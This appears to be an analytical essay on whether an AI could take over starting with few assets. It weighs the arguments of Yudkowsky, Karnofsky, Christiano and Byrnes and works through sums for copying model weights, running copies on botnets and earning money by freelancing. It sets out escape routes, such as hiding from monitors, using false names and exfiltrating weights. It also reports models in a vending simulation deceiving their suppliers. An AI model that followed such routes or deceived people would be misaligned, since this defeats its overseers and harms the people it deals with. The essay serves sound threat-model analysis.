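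This reply covers most of the list. Machines, electricity, network connections, couriers and laboratory services are for sale, and the AI's weights already contain the knowledge. An AI can also look for poorly defended computers, as a human thief does. But the reply doesn't cover everything, because sellers prefer customers with names and bank accounts, which is why Gwern has to give Clippy an artificial face. Sellers can also start checking customers more carefully, and owners can repair their computers' defences.

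An AI can't buy the absence of rivals or of an organised response, and it can only partly buy time unnoticed, by using false names and go-betweens. Bales distinguishes "power-to", the capacity to do things, from "power-over", the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, which helps to explain why. An AI can buy plenty of power-to from shops and server companies. But to remain unnoticed and unopposed, it has to influence what other people do, or be lucky. Gaining power-to can also make it harder to stay unnoticed, because every purchase or theft may leave a trace.

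### Secrecy, resistance and rivals

Kruel thought an AI could not keep a plan for world domination secret from its makers. To improve itself without losing its goals, it would have to understand its own workings well enough to predict what the improved version would do, and its makers could use the same methods to predict the AI. He assumed that programmers can inspect an AI's goals, which has not been true of today's models. As Kraus explains, nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and tell what behaviour they encode. But part of Kruel's argument still holds, because an AI that cannot read its own weights will also have trouble making sure that its successor has the same goals.

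People can also watch what an AI does without understanding its weights. Kraus suggests using cheap, fast language models to continuously review an AI's memories, outputs and emails. In the 2012 discussion, Gwern agreed that people would notice an AI in the middle of taking over the world, but thought this might be too late to be useful. Late detection would be less of a problem with an AI that had to spend years accumulating money than with one that needed only a night.

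Kraus lists what has to go right for Sable once its training ends. The model can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt it just as uncritically, and governments have no meaningful AI regulation. Intelligence agencies that detect its cyberattacks blame human hackers. A plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their online supplement that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says that claim would take a book of its own to assess. Institutions do fail, but one company's alarm failing for one night, as in Gwern's story, is much easier to believe than everybody failing to suspect an AI for years.

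Understanding AI's reviewer points out that anyone can avoid losing badly to a chess program by running a copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. By the same reasoning, he argues, an AI trying to take over would have to be dramatically smarter than humans advised by the second-best AI. He expects rival companies to catch up within months, though he grants that an AI that cracked the secrets of DNA in a week might gain enough of a lead. Bales adds that humans could ally with some AIs against others, and that the risk of retaliation might lead an AI to trade with humans instead of attacking them.

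Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans would not know how to steer the other AIs either, so the AIs might cooperate with each other and exclude humanity. Kraus thinks imperfect control over AIs might be enough to prevent widespread collusion. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the first AI would have to bargain with other AIs about as capable as itself and would probably have to share what they won. Humanity could then lose control of its future without any single AI having taken over.

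## Why argue from the weakest starting position

Real AIs will have owners, data centres and paying customers, so it may seem odd to worry about an AI that has none of these. The usual justification is an *a fortiori* argument, in which whatever holds in the harder case holds all the more in the easier one. If a locksmith opens your front door with a hairpin, you needn't wait to see what a burglar with a full set of tools could do. For AI, the argument runs like this:

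1. An AI of capability C could defeat humanity starting with almost no assets.
2. Having more assets never lowers an AI's chances.
3. Real AIs will have more assets than that.
4. Therefore, real AIs of capability C could defeat humanity.

### What a lower bound claims

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky defends something close to the opening premise. He claims that a sufficiently capable AI with a modest channel to the outside world could easily gain overpowering abilities independent of human infrastructure. He then retells his mail-order protein plan and calls it his "lower-bound model" of how such an AI would kill everyone if it had no wish to spare them.

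A lower bound is a figure that the true value cannot fall below. If you can count 300 people in a stadium from your seat, 300 is a lower bound on the attendance, even if the real figure is 40,000. Yudkowsky likewise claims that the AI could do at least as well as his plan. He says he uses nanotechnology because people have analysed in some detail the least it could do within known physics, and that minimum is already enough for his purposes.

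But if some of the 300 turn out to be cardboard cut-outs, the lower bound is wrong, and if the protein plan would fail, it sets no lower bound. If "sufficiently" means "capable enough to win", the premise is true by definition and we learn nothing from it about any AI that somebody might build. To make it a claim that could be wrong, we have to define C another way, such as the ability to design a working molecular machine from published data alone.

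### Could an empty-handed AI win?

One story can show that an AI takeover is conceivable, but not that it is probable. Suppose we divide the protein plan into six steps: the AI gets online, designs proteins that work, persuades a laboratory to make them, finds somebody to mix them, turns the crude result into useful machinery, and spreads that machinery before anyone can respond. If each step has a 70 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole plan has a chance of 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. A reader may believe the story because every step seems likely, but on these figures the plan would fail about seven times out of eight.

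Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, distrusts estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each 50 per cent, and so put his chances at 2 per cent. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four, and prediction markets gave him a 74 per cent chance of passing the other two, whereas Silver's figures implied 25 per cent. Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably failed to imagine how much he would revise his opinion of Trump if Trump got that far.

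An AI that has designed working parts for a molecular machine is evidently very able, so it will probably manage to find a helper too. If the design step has a 70 per cent chance and each of the other five then has 90 per cent, the chance of completing all six is 41 per cent, compared with 12 per cent if every step has 70 per cent. However, success at one step doesn't make every later step easier. For example, an AI's skill with proteins doesn't affect whether the laboratory checks its customers.

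Some commenters defended Silver's method. One who had made predictions for the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there used it all the time.

Estimates for single steps can also go out of date. Critics used to ask Yudkowsky how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized supercomputers. He remarks in *AGI Ruin* that this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. That is a fair reply, but predicting a protein's shape is a smaller task than designing proteins that assemble themselves into a factory.

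Defenders also reply that the AI can choose among many routes. If ten independent routes each have the 12 per cent chance we started with, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.7⁶)¹⁰, or about 71 per cent. *AGI Ruin* lists several routes. An AI might have permission to build nanotechnology, or it might get online without permission and pay someone to put the ingredients together. It might hack enough machines to build an AI smarter than itself, or manipulate people through whatever channel it has. It might also improve itself until it can do one of these things.

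Some of these routes share steps, so they are not independent. Two of them require nanotechnology, and both fail if nobody can develop it by thought alone. Suppose all ten routes in the calculation share one of their six steps, such as going unnoticed for a month. The chance that at least one route works then falls from 71 to 59 per cent, and adding more routes could never raise it above 70 per cent, the chance of the shared step. If that step had only a 10 per cent chance, the total could never exceed 10 per cent.

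Failed attempts can also spoil later ones. Yudkowsky writes that an AI trying to save the world by destroying every GPU before somebody else builds a dangerous AI would not get a thousand failed tries, because people would notice. A hostile AI would not get that many either, for the same reason.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a further error. Suppose ten mutually exclusive routes each have a 2 per cent chance, but somebody guesses 5 per cent for each. The total comes out at 50 per cent instead of 20, although no single guess was far off. People rarely do this sum openly. More often they just call the case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, so nobody can check the guesses.

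Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, instead lists what humanity must get right to survive. He puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90 per cent. He concedes that multiplying the chances of getting each item right would understate the chance of survival, because a world competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others.

A commenter called titotal objected that Soares took the AI's victory for granted without stating it as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, answered that human intelligence is a low standard to beat. He noted that people cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads in under a second. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, an AI that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and in about 72 hours surpassed what people had learned about the game in 2,500 years. Bensinger granted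 that success at Go proves nothing about science that depends on physical data. His examples are a reason to expect AIs far more capable than people, but they don't establish how capable an AI must be to win starting with nothing.

### Do more assets always help?

Real AIs will probably have more assets than the AI in the protein plan. Karnofsky, in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, expects companies to use AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, and perhaps to let them operate robots and weapons. But most of these assets would still belong to people, who tend to monitor how others use their property.

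The premise that more assets never lower an AI's chances of taking over may fail for an AI that can't get away from its monitors. An owner can usually leave an asset unused, so having more assets usually does no harm. But an AI inside a large company may have a hundred thousand GPUs at its disposal while engineers log what it does, other programs review its output, and somebody can switch it off. A runaway copy on one rented server has far fewer resources, but perhaps nobody is watching it. If the company's AI could leave whenever it liked, the premise would hold, because the AI could always become a runaway and so would be at least as well placed as one.

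A company may also know more about its AI's abilities than it does in the takeover stories. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), written partly in reply to Yudkowsky's list, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano points out that companies constantly train their AIs to do impressive-looking things, and that this training selects strongly against any AI that doesn't. He argues that by the time an AI can develop molecular nanotechnology, people will already have seen AIs do something slightly less impressive. Sable could hide its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but if Christiano is right, its makers would have had some warning from earlier models.

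Assets held by other AIs can also make a takeover harder for a lone AI. Karnofsky considers a cautious world in which people give human-level AI only a tiny share of the available computing power. A single AI could hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies, and earn money to rent more machines, with little competition for server space. From outside, this might look like a group of people renting servers for financial trading. Karnofsky thinks such a world, which the researcher Carl Shulman describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", may in many ways be more dangerous than a world full of AIs. Christiano similarly expects well-behaved AIs to use up opportunities that a hostile one would have needed for explosive growth.

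### How capable is capable enough?

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion covers only AIs of capability C, and C may be enormous. Let C(a) be the least capability an AI with assets a would need to win. If more assets never hurt, C(a) never rises as a increases, so its highest value is C(0), the capability needed by an AI that starts with nothing, as in a lone seed scenario. Such a scenario therefore gives an upper bound on the capability an AI would need, whatever its assets. If Yudkowsky is right, the danger begins at C(0) or below, and it could begin at a much lower capability for an AI that a company has already supplied with money and machines.

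Christiano doubts that an AI as capable as the one Yudkowsky describes will ever face a world like today's. He argues that before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AIs will either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research, which would give defenders much better tools.

Christiano still thinks AIs have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He agrees that the sudden doom Yudkowsky describes would follow if someone were magically handed an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it, or make it pursue what its makers intended. But he expects people to develop such an AI in stages, with weaker ones changing the world first. Anyone who watches only for an AI that could take over from nothing may therefore be watching for the wrong thing, and may act too late.

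Even if critics show that laboratories would refuse the AI's order, or that nobody can design molecular machines without years of experiments, they haven't shown that no AI could take over. Understanding AI's reviewer makes a good objection to scenarios in which a rogue AI starts with a massive material disadvantage, but the objection has less force against an AI that already runs factories for its owners. Even Yudkowsky's list includes an AI with permission to build nanotechnology, which wouldn't need to trick a stranger into mixing the contents of parcels.

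### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Karnofsky makes the argument without assuming extreme capability. He supposes that around 2036 somebody builds an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. He also assumes for the moment that such AIs will coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the question of why they would to other essays.

His calculation rests on the difference between training a model, which takes a vast amount of computing once, and running it afterwards, which takes far less. He adapts his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing needed for an AI that could transform the world. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetical operation on a computer. He assumes 10³⁰ FLOP for training and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for running one copy, so that

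10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

Whoever trained the AI could therefore use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the US armed forces with their reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on each machine, which might bring their number into the billions.

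The result depends on assumptions made in 2022. Karnofsky assumes that each copy needs about a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. With the central estimate and the same training run, the company could run about 30 million copies instead of 300 million. However, he notes that using all the report's central assumptions, which put the AI's arrival later, would give a higher figure than his. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* questions whether people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, and whether so many would be useful outside certain sectors. But it finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible and doesn't consider the number critical to it.

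A bigger difficulty is that the copies begin on their makers' machines. Karnofsky admits that people could shut down the few sites that hold most of the servers, and that the AIs would therefore need their own headquarters. They might get human allies to rent property under the humans' own names. They might also stay in the company's data centre and pretend to do useful work, or make a deal with a government. He offers these as speculative examples, and his confidence comes from how many AIs there would be and how skilled they would be.

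Karnofsky assumes less capable AI than Yudkowsky does, but with many more resources. The copies have to act together without their makers finding out in time, but they don't have to invent molecular machines or even be cleverer than their opponents. If nanotechnology were proved impossible, Yudkowsky's protein plan would fail, while Karnofsky's argument would be almost unaffected. Good monitoring inside AI companies would be a much more serious obstacle to the takeover Karnofsky describes.

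### Can anyone test these stories?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables and a long story about an AI called Sable instead of evidence. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and they open by remarking that their critics say their work will destroy the world. They ask for a theory backed by evidence, not an existing hostile superintelligence as proof. They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs and none about earlier systems.

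They mainly criticize the theory of why AIs would acquire alien motives, which is separate from whether an AI could win from nothing. But they also reject the sharp line that Yudkowsky and Soares draw between an AI too weak to kill everyone and one that would certainly succeed. They point out that Microsoft is in between, since nobody could easily shut it down and it could not easily take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through the same middle range, where people can observe problems and correct them.

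Someone reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one reader said that a logical argument is evidence too, and that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable, so the lack of examples today is weak evidence against it. Another wanted the critics to answer the strongest version of the case, whether or not it was in the book, and thought an AI with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous enough without being alien. A third replied that this would be a different argument from the one Yudkowsky and Soares make. That is true, but a reader who wants to know whether AI is dangerous has reason to care about both.

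The complaint is strongest against lone seed scenarios when their defenders keep changing the plan. If a critic finds a fatal flaw in the protein plan and the defender answers that a superintelligence would think of something better, then the conclusion never depended on the plan. The plan was meant as a lower bound, and it can only serve as one if it would work as described. The defender may still be right about the superintelligence, but needs another reason to think so.

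People can test whether an AI can earn money, copy itself to another machine or hire someone under a false name, but they can't safely test whether it could overpower humanity by letting it try. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagrees that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. He thinks Yudkowsky often confuses these two claims.

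We can also check a story's assumptions about AI development against events. One of the predictions Christiano says Yudkowsky got wrong is that real AI would probably come from a small group instead of a large industry. The difference matters for lone seed scenarios because a small group's AI would start with far less computing power and far fewer people around it than a large company's AI.

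## From a small seed program to a very large trained model

Yudkowsky expected AI to come from a small group partly because he pictured it as a compact program that a few people with the right insight would write. It would run on ordinary machines and improve by rewriting its own code. AI companies have instead built models that fill racks of specialised chips, and no programmer wrote their abilities. A lone AI of this kind would have different strengths and problems from the one in the early stories.

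### How the seed became small

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, imagined a large machine. Good (1962) worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, perhaps "by becoming larger". He guessed that this would happen in 1978. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he wrote that the first machine to surpass every human intellect would most likely "incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry". It could design better machines, he argued, because designing machines is intellectual work.

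By the time Yudkowsky began writing about seed AI, around 2001, the emphasis had moved from circuitry to code. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem, which would take new insight rather than faster chips. If so, a small team without a data centre could build it first. They pictured an AI that might make a million successive changes to its code without any catastrophic effects. They hoped programmers could obtain strong guarantees about the AI's motives, because chips carry out code almost perfectly predictably. That hope depends on the AI being made of code that people can read and reason about.

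In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k, and the reaction grows if k is above 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out after a delay, and without them k would have been below 1. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

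Yudkowsky did not claim that minds behave like uranium. He used k to separate three views of self-improvement:

- Fizzle: an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gets back only log(w). With logarithms to base 10, 1,000 units bring a gain of 3. If the AI reinvests the 3, it gets log(1,003), or 3.0013, which is hardly any better.
- Combustion: returns are just high enough to keep growth going, as they have been in the world economy, and any one AI contributes little next to billions of people. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson.
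- Explosion: the AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals "orders of magnitude more hardware" on existing servers. It does not have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory, so it can reinvest each gain almost at once.

Yudkowsky defended the idea of an intelligence explosion with evidence from human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. People then invented farming, science and computers even though they could not enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, and an AI could do both. He admitted that this version of the argument was heavily oversimplified. Even if it is right, it shows only that better minds are not hopelessly hard to make. An explosion also requires each round of improvement to be quick.

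### Twelve thousand copies on borrowed machines

An early estimate on LessWrong gives an idea of how little hardware some people thought such a program would need. A sceptic had argued that an AI would struggle to get resources, and a commenter replied with some arithmetic about Folding@Home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to protein research. Its 290,000 active machines, mostly home computers and PlayStations, performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Some botnets reportedly had about 350,000 members. The commenter supposed that home computers would be a hundred times as fast in twenty years, and that an AI would need at least 10¹³ operations a second to run:

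10¹⁵ × (350,000 ÷ 290,000) × 100 ÷ 10¹³ ≈ 12,000.

An AI that controlled as many computers as one of those botnets did could therefore expand about 12,000-fold, either by running that many copies or by giving one copy that much more computing power. The calculation is correct, given its assumptions. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* lists the best machine of the late 1990s at 1.5 trillion operations a second, so reaching 10¹³ operations a second would have taken about seven of them. The commenter's future home computers would each do about a thirtieth of 10¹³.

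### A trillion numbers that nobody wrote

To make a language model, engineers write a fairly short program that sets up a huge collection of random numbers, called weights. The program uses the weights to predict the next word of a text, compares the prediction with the real word, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the real word would have been more likely. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text, and further training follows. The trained model can write working software or explain protein chemistry, using weights that no engineer set by hand.

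The French company Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, which makes it possible to work out how much data a runaway AI would have to take with it. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives that model's size as 1.05 trillion parameters, or weights. The space they take up depends on how precisely each one is stored.

| | One byte per parameter | Half a byte per parameter |
|---|---|---|
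| Size of the weights | 1.05 terabytes | 525 gigabytes |
| Chips needed, at 80 gigabytes each | 14 | 7 |
| Copying time at 100 megabits a second | 23 hours 20 minutes | 11 hours 40 minutes |
| Copying time at 10 gigabits a second | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |

The chip count is 1,050 ÷ 80, or 13.1, rounded up to 14. At eight bits to a byte, the file has 8.4 × 10¹² bits and takes 84,000 seconds (about 23 hours) to copy at 100 megabits a second, the speed of a decent home connection. Gwern's Clippy had to move fifty terabytes, which would take 46 days at that speed. To finish in an eight-hour night, it would need about 14 gigabits a second. Mistral's model may be a poor guide to the size of the most capable models, though. Gerke, in *Large 4*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's stronger models are well ahead of Mistral's at software development, and those companies don't publish how large their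 models are.

These figures leave out the working memory that a model needs for the text it is processing. Red Hat warns that people whose chips have less memory may have to limit how much text Mistral's previous large model, which has 675 billion parameters, handles at once. vLLM's guide to running that model, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, gives a set-up of eight H200 chips at one byte per parameter, although five of these 141-gigabyte chips could hold the weights. If Large 4 needed spare memory in the same proportion, the 14 chips in the table would become 22.

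Storing each number in half a byte also reduces quality somewhat. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4* reports similar performance overall for the older model, but a drop on inputs longer than about 64,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That drop would affect an AI that had to keep track of a long plan. The copying times apply only if the AI can read the file and nobody interrupts the transfer.

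In one respect, the table overstates the hardware needed to run Large 4. The model uses only 52 billion of its parameters for each token, and the selection changes from token to token. Someone with fewer chips could still run it by keeping most of the weights in slower storage and fetching them when needed, though it would be very slow, as Clippy was on its first stolen server.

By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per active parameter to produce a token, which comes to roughly 10¹¹ operations for Large 4. At the forum estimate of 10¹³ operations a second, it could produce nearly 100 tokens a second, faster than anyone can read. The commenter's guess about arithmetic is surprisingly accurate for a present-day model, but it left out memory and the connections between machines.

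Suppose each home computer has 16 gigabytes of memory to spare. At one byte per parameter, one copy of Large 4 needs 66 of these computers, and each has to pass its results to the next over the internet. If every transfer takes 30 milliseconds, a token takes about two seconds. A botnet of 350,000 computers has enough memory for about 5,300 copies, but each copy would write at the pace of a slow typist and would stall if one of its computers went offline and no other could take over. A copy could make up some of the lost output by working on several texts at once, but an AI would still have good reason to prefer a data centre.

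### What the old story loses and gains

A trained model can't improve itself quickly in the way the early writers imagined. Its abilities are spread over a trillion numbers, and nobody knows which of them to change to make it a better strategist. It could write the training program for a more capable successor, as a human engineer could, but somebody would have to pay for the training, which one critic of Yudkowsky put at a billion dollars. Some changes are quicker, such as giving the model better tools or a little extra training on a particular task, but they don't produce a new mind.

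A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* expects people and AIs to build the first few generations of self-improving AI together. Each generation would take a few months and be less than twice as good as the one before. The commenter expects software to bring a total improvement of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold before progress has to wait for new hardware, and is most concerned about a roughly 100-fold improvement within six to twelve months. At three months per generation, four generations in a year would give less than a 16-fold improvement, so reaching 100-fold in that time would require later generations to come faster or improve by more. Even a 100-fold improvement in six months would be far slower than in stories where an AI becomes more than 10,000 times better within days.

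A powerful AI is also less likely than before to be built in someone's garage. Mistral, which is not among the leading companies, says it used 3,800 Nvidia chips to train Large 4. An AI built by a project of this size has a large staff around it from the beginning, which makes it harder to start in secret.

Yudkowsky's seed AI would have had to become intelligent before it could earn or steal anything, but a trained model may have something to sell, or know how to break into something, on its first day. This largely removes the early form of Kruel's regress, in which an AI needs resources to become clever enough to get resources.

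The data centres already exist too. Even if the chips that trained Large 4 had only 80 gigabytes of memory each (they have more), a copy would fit on 14 of them, and 3,800 could hold 271 copies. Every copy would start with all the original's skills, whereas a human expert would have to spend years training 270 equally good colleagues. An escaped model would have to get other machines, but if the company has published the weights, it could download a fresh copy wherever it found enough chips instead of taking the weights with it.

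### Could AI become small again?

Ordinary progress is already making some models smaller. According to LabIndex's *Mistral Medium 3.5*, a 128-billion-parameter model that Mistral released in April 2026 scored higher on a general index of ability than any earlier Mistral model. If the listing is right, it beat a model more than five times its size that was less than five months old. But it takes more computation per token, because it uses all its parameters, about three times as many as the larger model uses. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced a model with 14 billion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, it takes up 7 gigabytes, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card and can be copied in less than ten minutes at 100 megabits a second.

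If this continues, home computers could become a good hiding place for an AI after all. But a model small enough to run at home may still have been trained in a very large data centre, and making a better one may take another long training run. So smaller models don't make it plausible again that an AI could be built in a garage or quickly rewrite itself.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety and focuses on the brain's algorithms, expects a more complete return to the old picture. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He thinks a different kind of AI will be able to, once somebody discovers what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

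Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that this core exists. The brain's design has to fit into the genome, which is rather small, and evolution has changed it little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that design invented farming and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the savannah. Byrnes thinks this ability comes mostly from the cortex, which has about 100 million similar units and learns nearly everything from scratch. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours without anyone running a research project first, and Byrnes thinks an AI that learned the way people do could do this too.

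Byrnes guesses that an AI with human ability and speed would need about one gaming GPU, even for training. Once the new method produced anything impressive, he thinks reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models become superintelligent, the same progress takes millions of person-years. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train such an AI, so governments that watched only the giant data centres would miss most of them.

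Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes does not rely on recursive self-improvement. He argues that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, the same competence will have made it excellent at everything else. His AI would be small, like the old seed AI, but it would arrive in a world that had already bought enough chips, by his estimate, to run hundreds of millions of copies. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that without a conceptual breakthrough, the AI would pursue its goals with no concern for whether people lived or died.

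Byrnes also defends the expectation that AI might come from a small group. Christiano's remark about that expectation is ambiguous, though it is easy to read as calling it a failed prediction. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* points out that the word "incorrectly" in Christiano's sentence may apply only to a bet Yudkowsky made about the Higgs boson. If so, Christiano was only reporting that Yudkowsky held the view about small groups.

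If such a powerful method exists, Byrnes needs to explain why nobody has found it. He admits that sudden breakthroughs of great commercial value are rare, but mentions wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, which people could have invented years earlier. These are weak examples because hardly anyone was paid to look for a better suitcase, whereas by Byrnes's own account people have spent decades and billions of dollars looking for the brain's algorithm. His comparison with the Riemann hypothesis is better, because a million-dollar prize and the prospect of lasting fame have not produced a proof, yet the proof may still turn out to be short.

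Byrnes claims that language models will stop short but says he won't argue for this in his post, and the evidence since then doesn't obviously favour it. Gerke reports that in Mistral's own tests, Large 4 completed 59.9 per cent of the tasks in a benchmark of multi-step work, up from 6.3 per cent for its predecessor. These tasks are far from founding a company, but the improvement doesn't suggest that language models are near their limit.

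Some readers doubted that a clever design could replace so much hardware. One noted that several rival designs for language models perform about as well as the standard one, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. Another replied that all these designs might share the same limitation. A third reader estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations, perhaps as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. A small company could afford that. However, a gaming card that performed 10¹⁴ operations a second would take 95 years to perform that many, so Byrnes's single card is enough only if learning takes far less computing.

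A more serious objection is that somebody will have part of the method before anyone has all of it, and a company with a large data centre can make up for the missing parts by using more computing power or by combining the parts it has with a language model. Byrnes replies that the parts would achieve nothing new until nearly all of them were in place. But the human brain evolved in small steps, and each step presumably had to be useful to the animal that had it. Another commenter answered that steam engines also developed step by step, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may get no movement until the last piece is in.

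The reader who raised this objection expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a far larger cluster will train an AI that can do much of the work of AI research. The first AI of the new kind would then appear in a large data centre, and its makers would have time to study it before anyone could build one in a basement.

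## Earning or stealing the first money

An AI that leaves its makers has to find the money for the machines it runs on. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), a small lab's account of its own experiment, gives an idea of how much it might need. Seven agents used about $2,800 of computing in three days, or about $133 per agent per day. Writers have suggested that an AI could earn such sums by freelancing, running a business or trading, or get them through gifts or theft.

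### Freelance work

Defenders of lone-AI scenarios have long liked online freelance work because it is legal and attracts little attention. The AI needs hardly any capital, but it needs an account in somebody's name on a site such as Upwork, a way to receive payments, and the ability to do work that clients will accept.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether clients would accept freelance work done by AI agents. It uses 240 real projects, mostly from Upwork freelancers, in fields ranging from architecture to data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Human judges then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The freelancers' work had cost a median of $200 per project and an average of $632.60.

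The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8 per cent of the projects to this standard. When the index came out less than a year earlier, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project and the other models up to $50, so we can roughly compare income with computing costs. If the accepted projects paid the average price, 100 attempts would bring in 100 × success rate × $632.60.

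| Model | Projects accepted | Income from 100 attempts | Most it could spend on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $5,300 | $5,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $4,000 | $5,000 |

On these figures, the agents roughly break even. The real result could be better, since the testers chose limits that most projects wouldn't reach. It could also be much worse, because a few expensive projects raise the average price. At the median price, Fable 5 would earn only about $3,200.

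An agent would do better if it accepted only the projects it could finish well. If Fable 5 could identify those in advance, it would spend at most $2,370 to earn the same $10,000. But AI models are poor judges of this kind of work. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI agent mark the projects, it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 handed in an attractive picture from an image generator along with a misshapen 3D model. A client who opened both files would probably refuse to pay.

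The index also doesn't measure how a newcomer gets hired. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* excluded projects that require direct contact with clients. The freelancers recruited for it had done an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork, whereas an AI with a new account would have no record. Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on this index and two similar ones wouldn't mean that AI could do whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

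The market for cheap freelance work is shrinking. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 per cent for all projects. Customers who used to pay for a translation or a poster can now make one themselves with ChatGPT. Contracts for generative AI and creative work grew by 90 per cent in a year, but the average payment fell by 13 per cent.

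Once AI can do a kind of job well, clients may stop advertising for freelancers to do it. An escaped copy of a commercial model would have to compete with its maker, which sells the same skills to anyone and has cheaper access to chips. Freelancing would suit an AI that was more capable than any model on sale, since its customers couldn't get the same work elsewhere.

### Running a business

Before an AI shopkeeper can sell anything, it needs money to buy stock, suppliers who will deal with it, and somebody to fill the shelves. *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by the AI safety company Andon Labs, tests the management side by giving a model $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of about $15,515, which is 31 times what it started with but a profit of only $41 a day.

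Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports September tests of three newer models. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 on its own, but $10,530 when the other two models ran machines at the same location. All three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Real suppliers who noticed would probably demand payment in advance or stop delivering, so the models might earn less outside the simulation.

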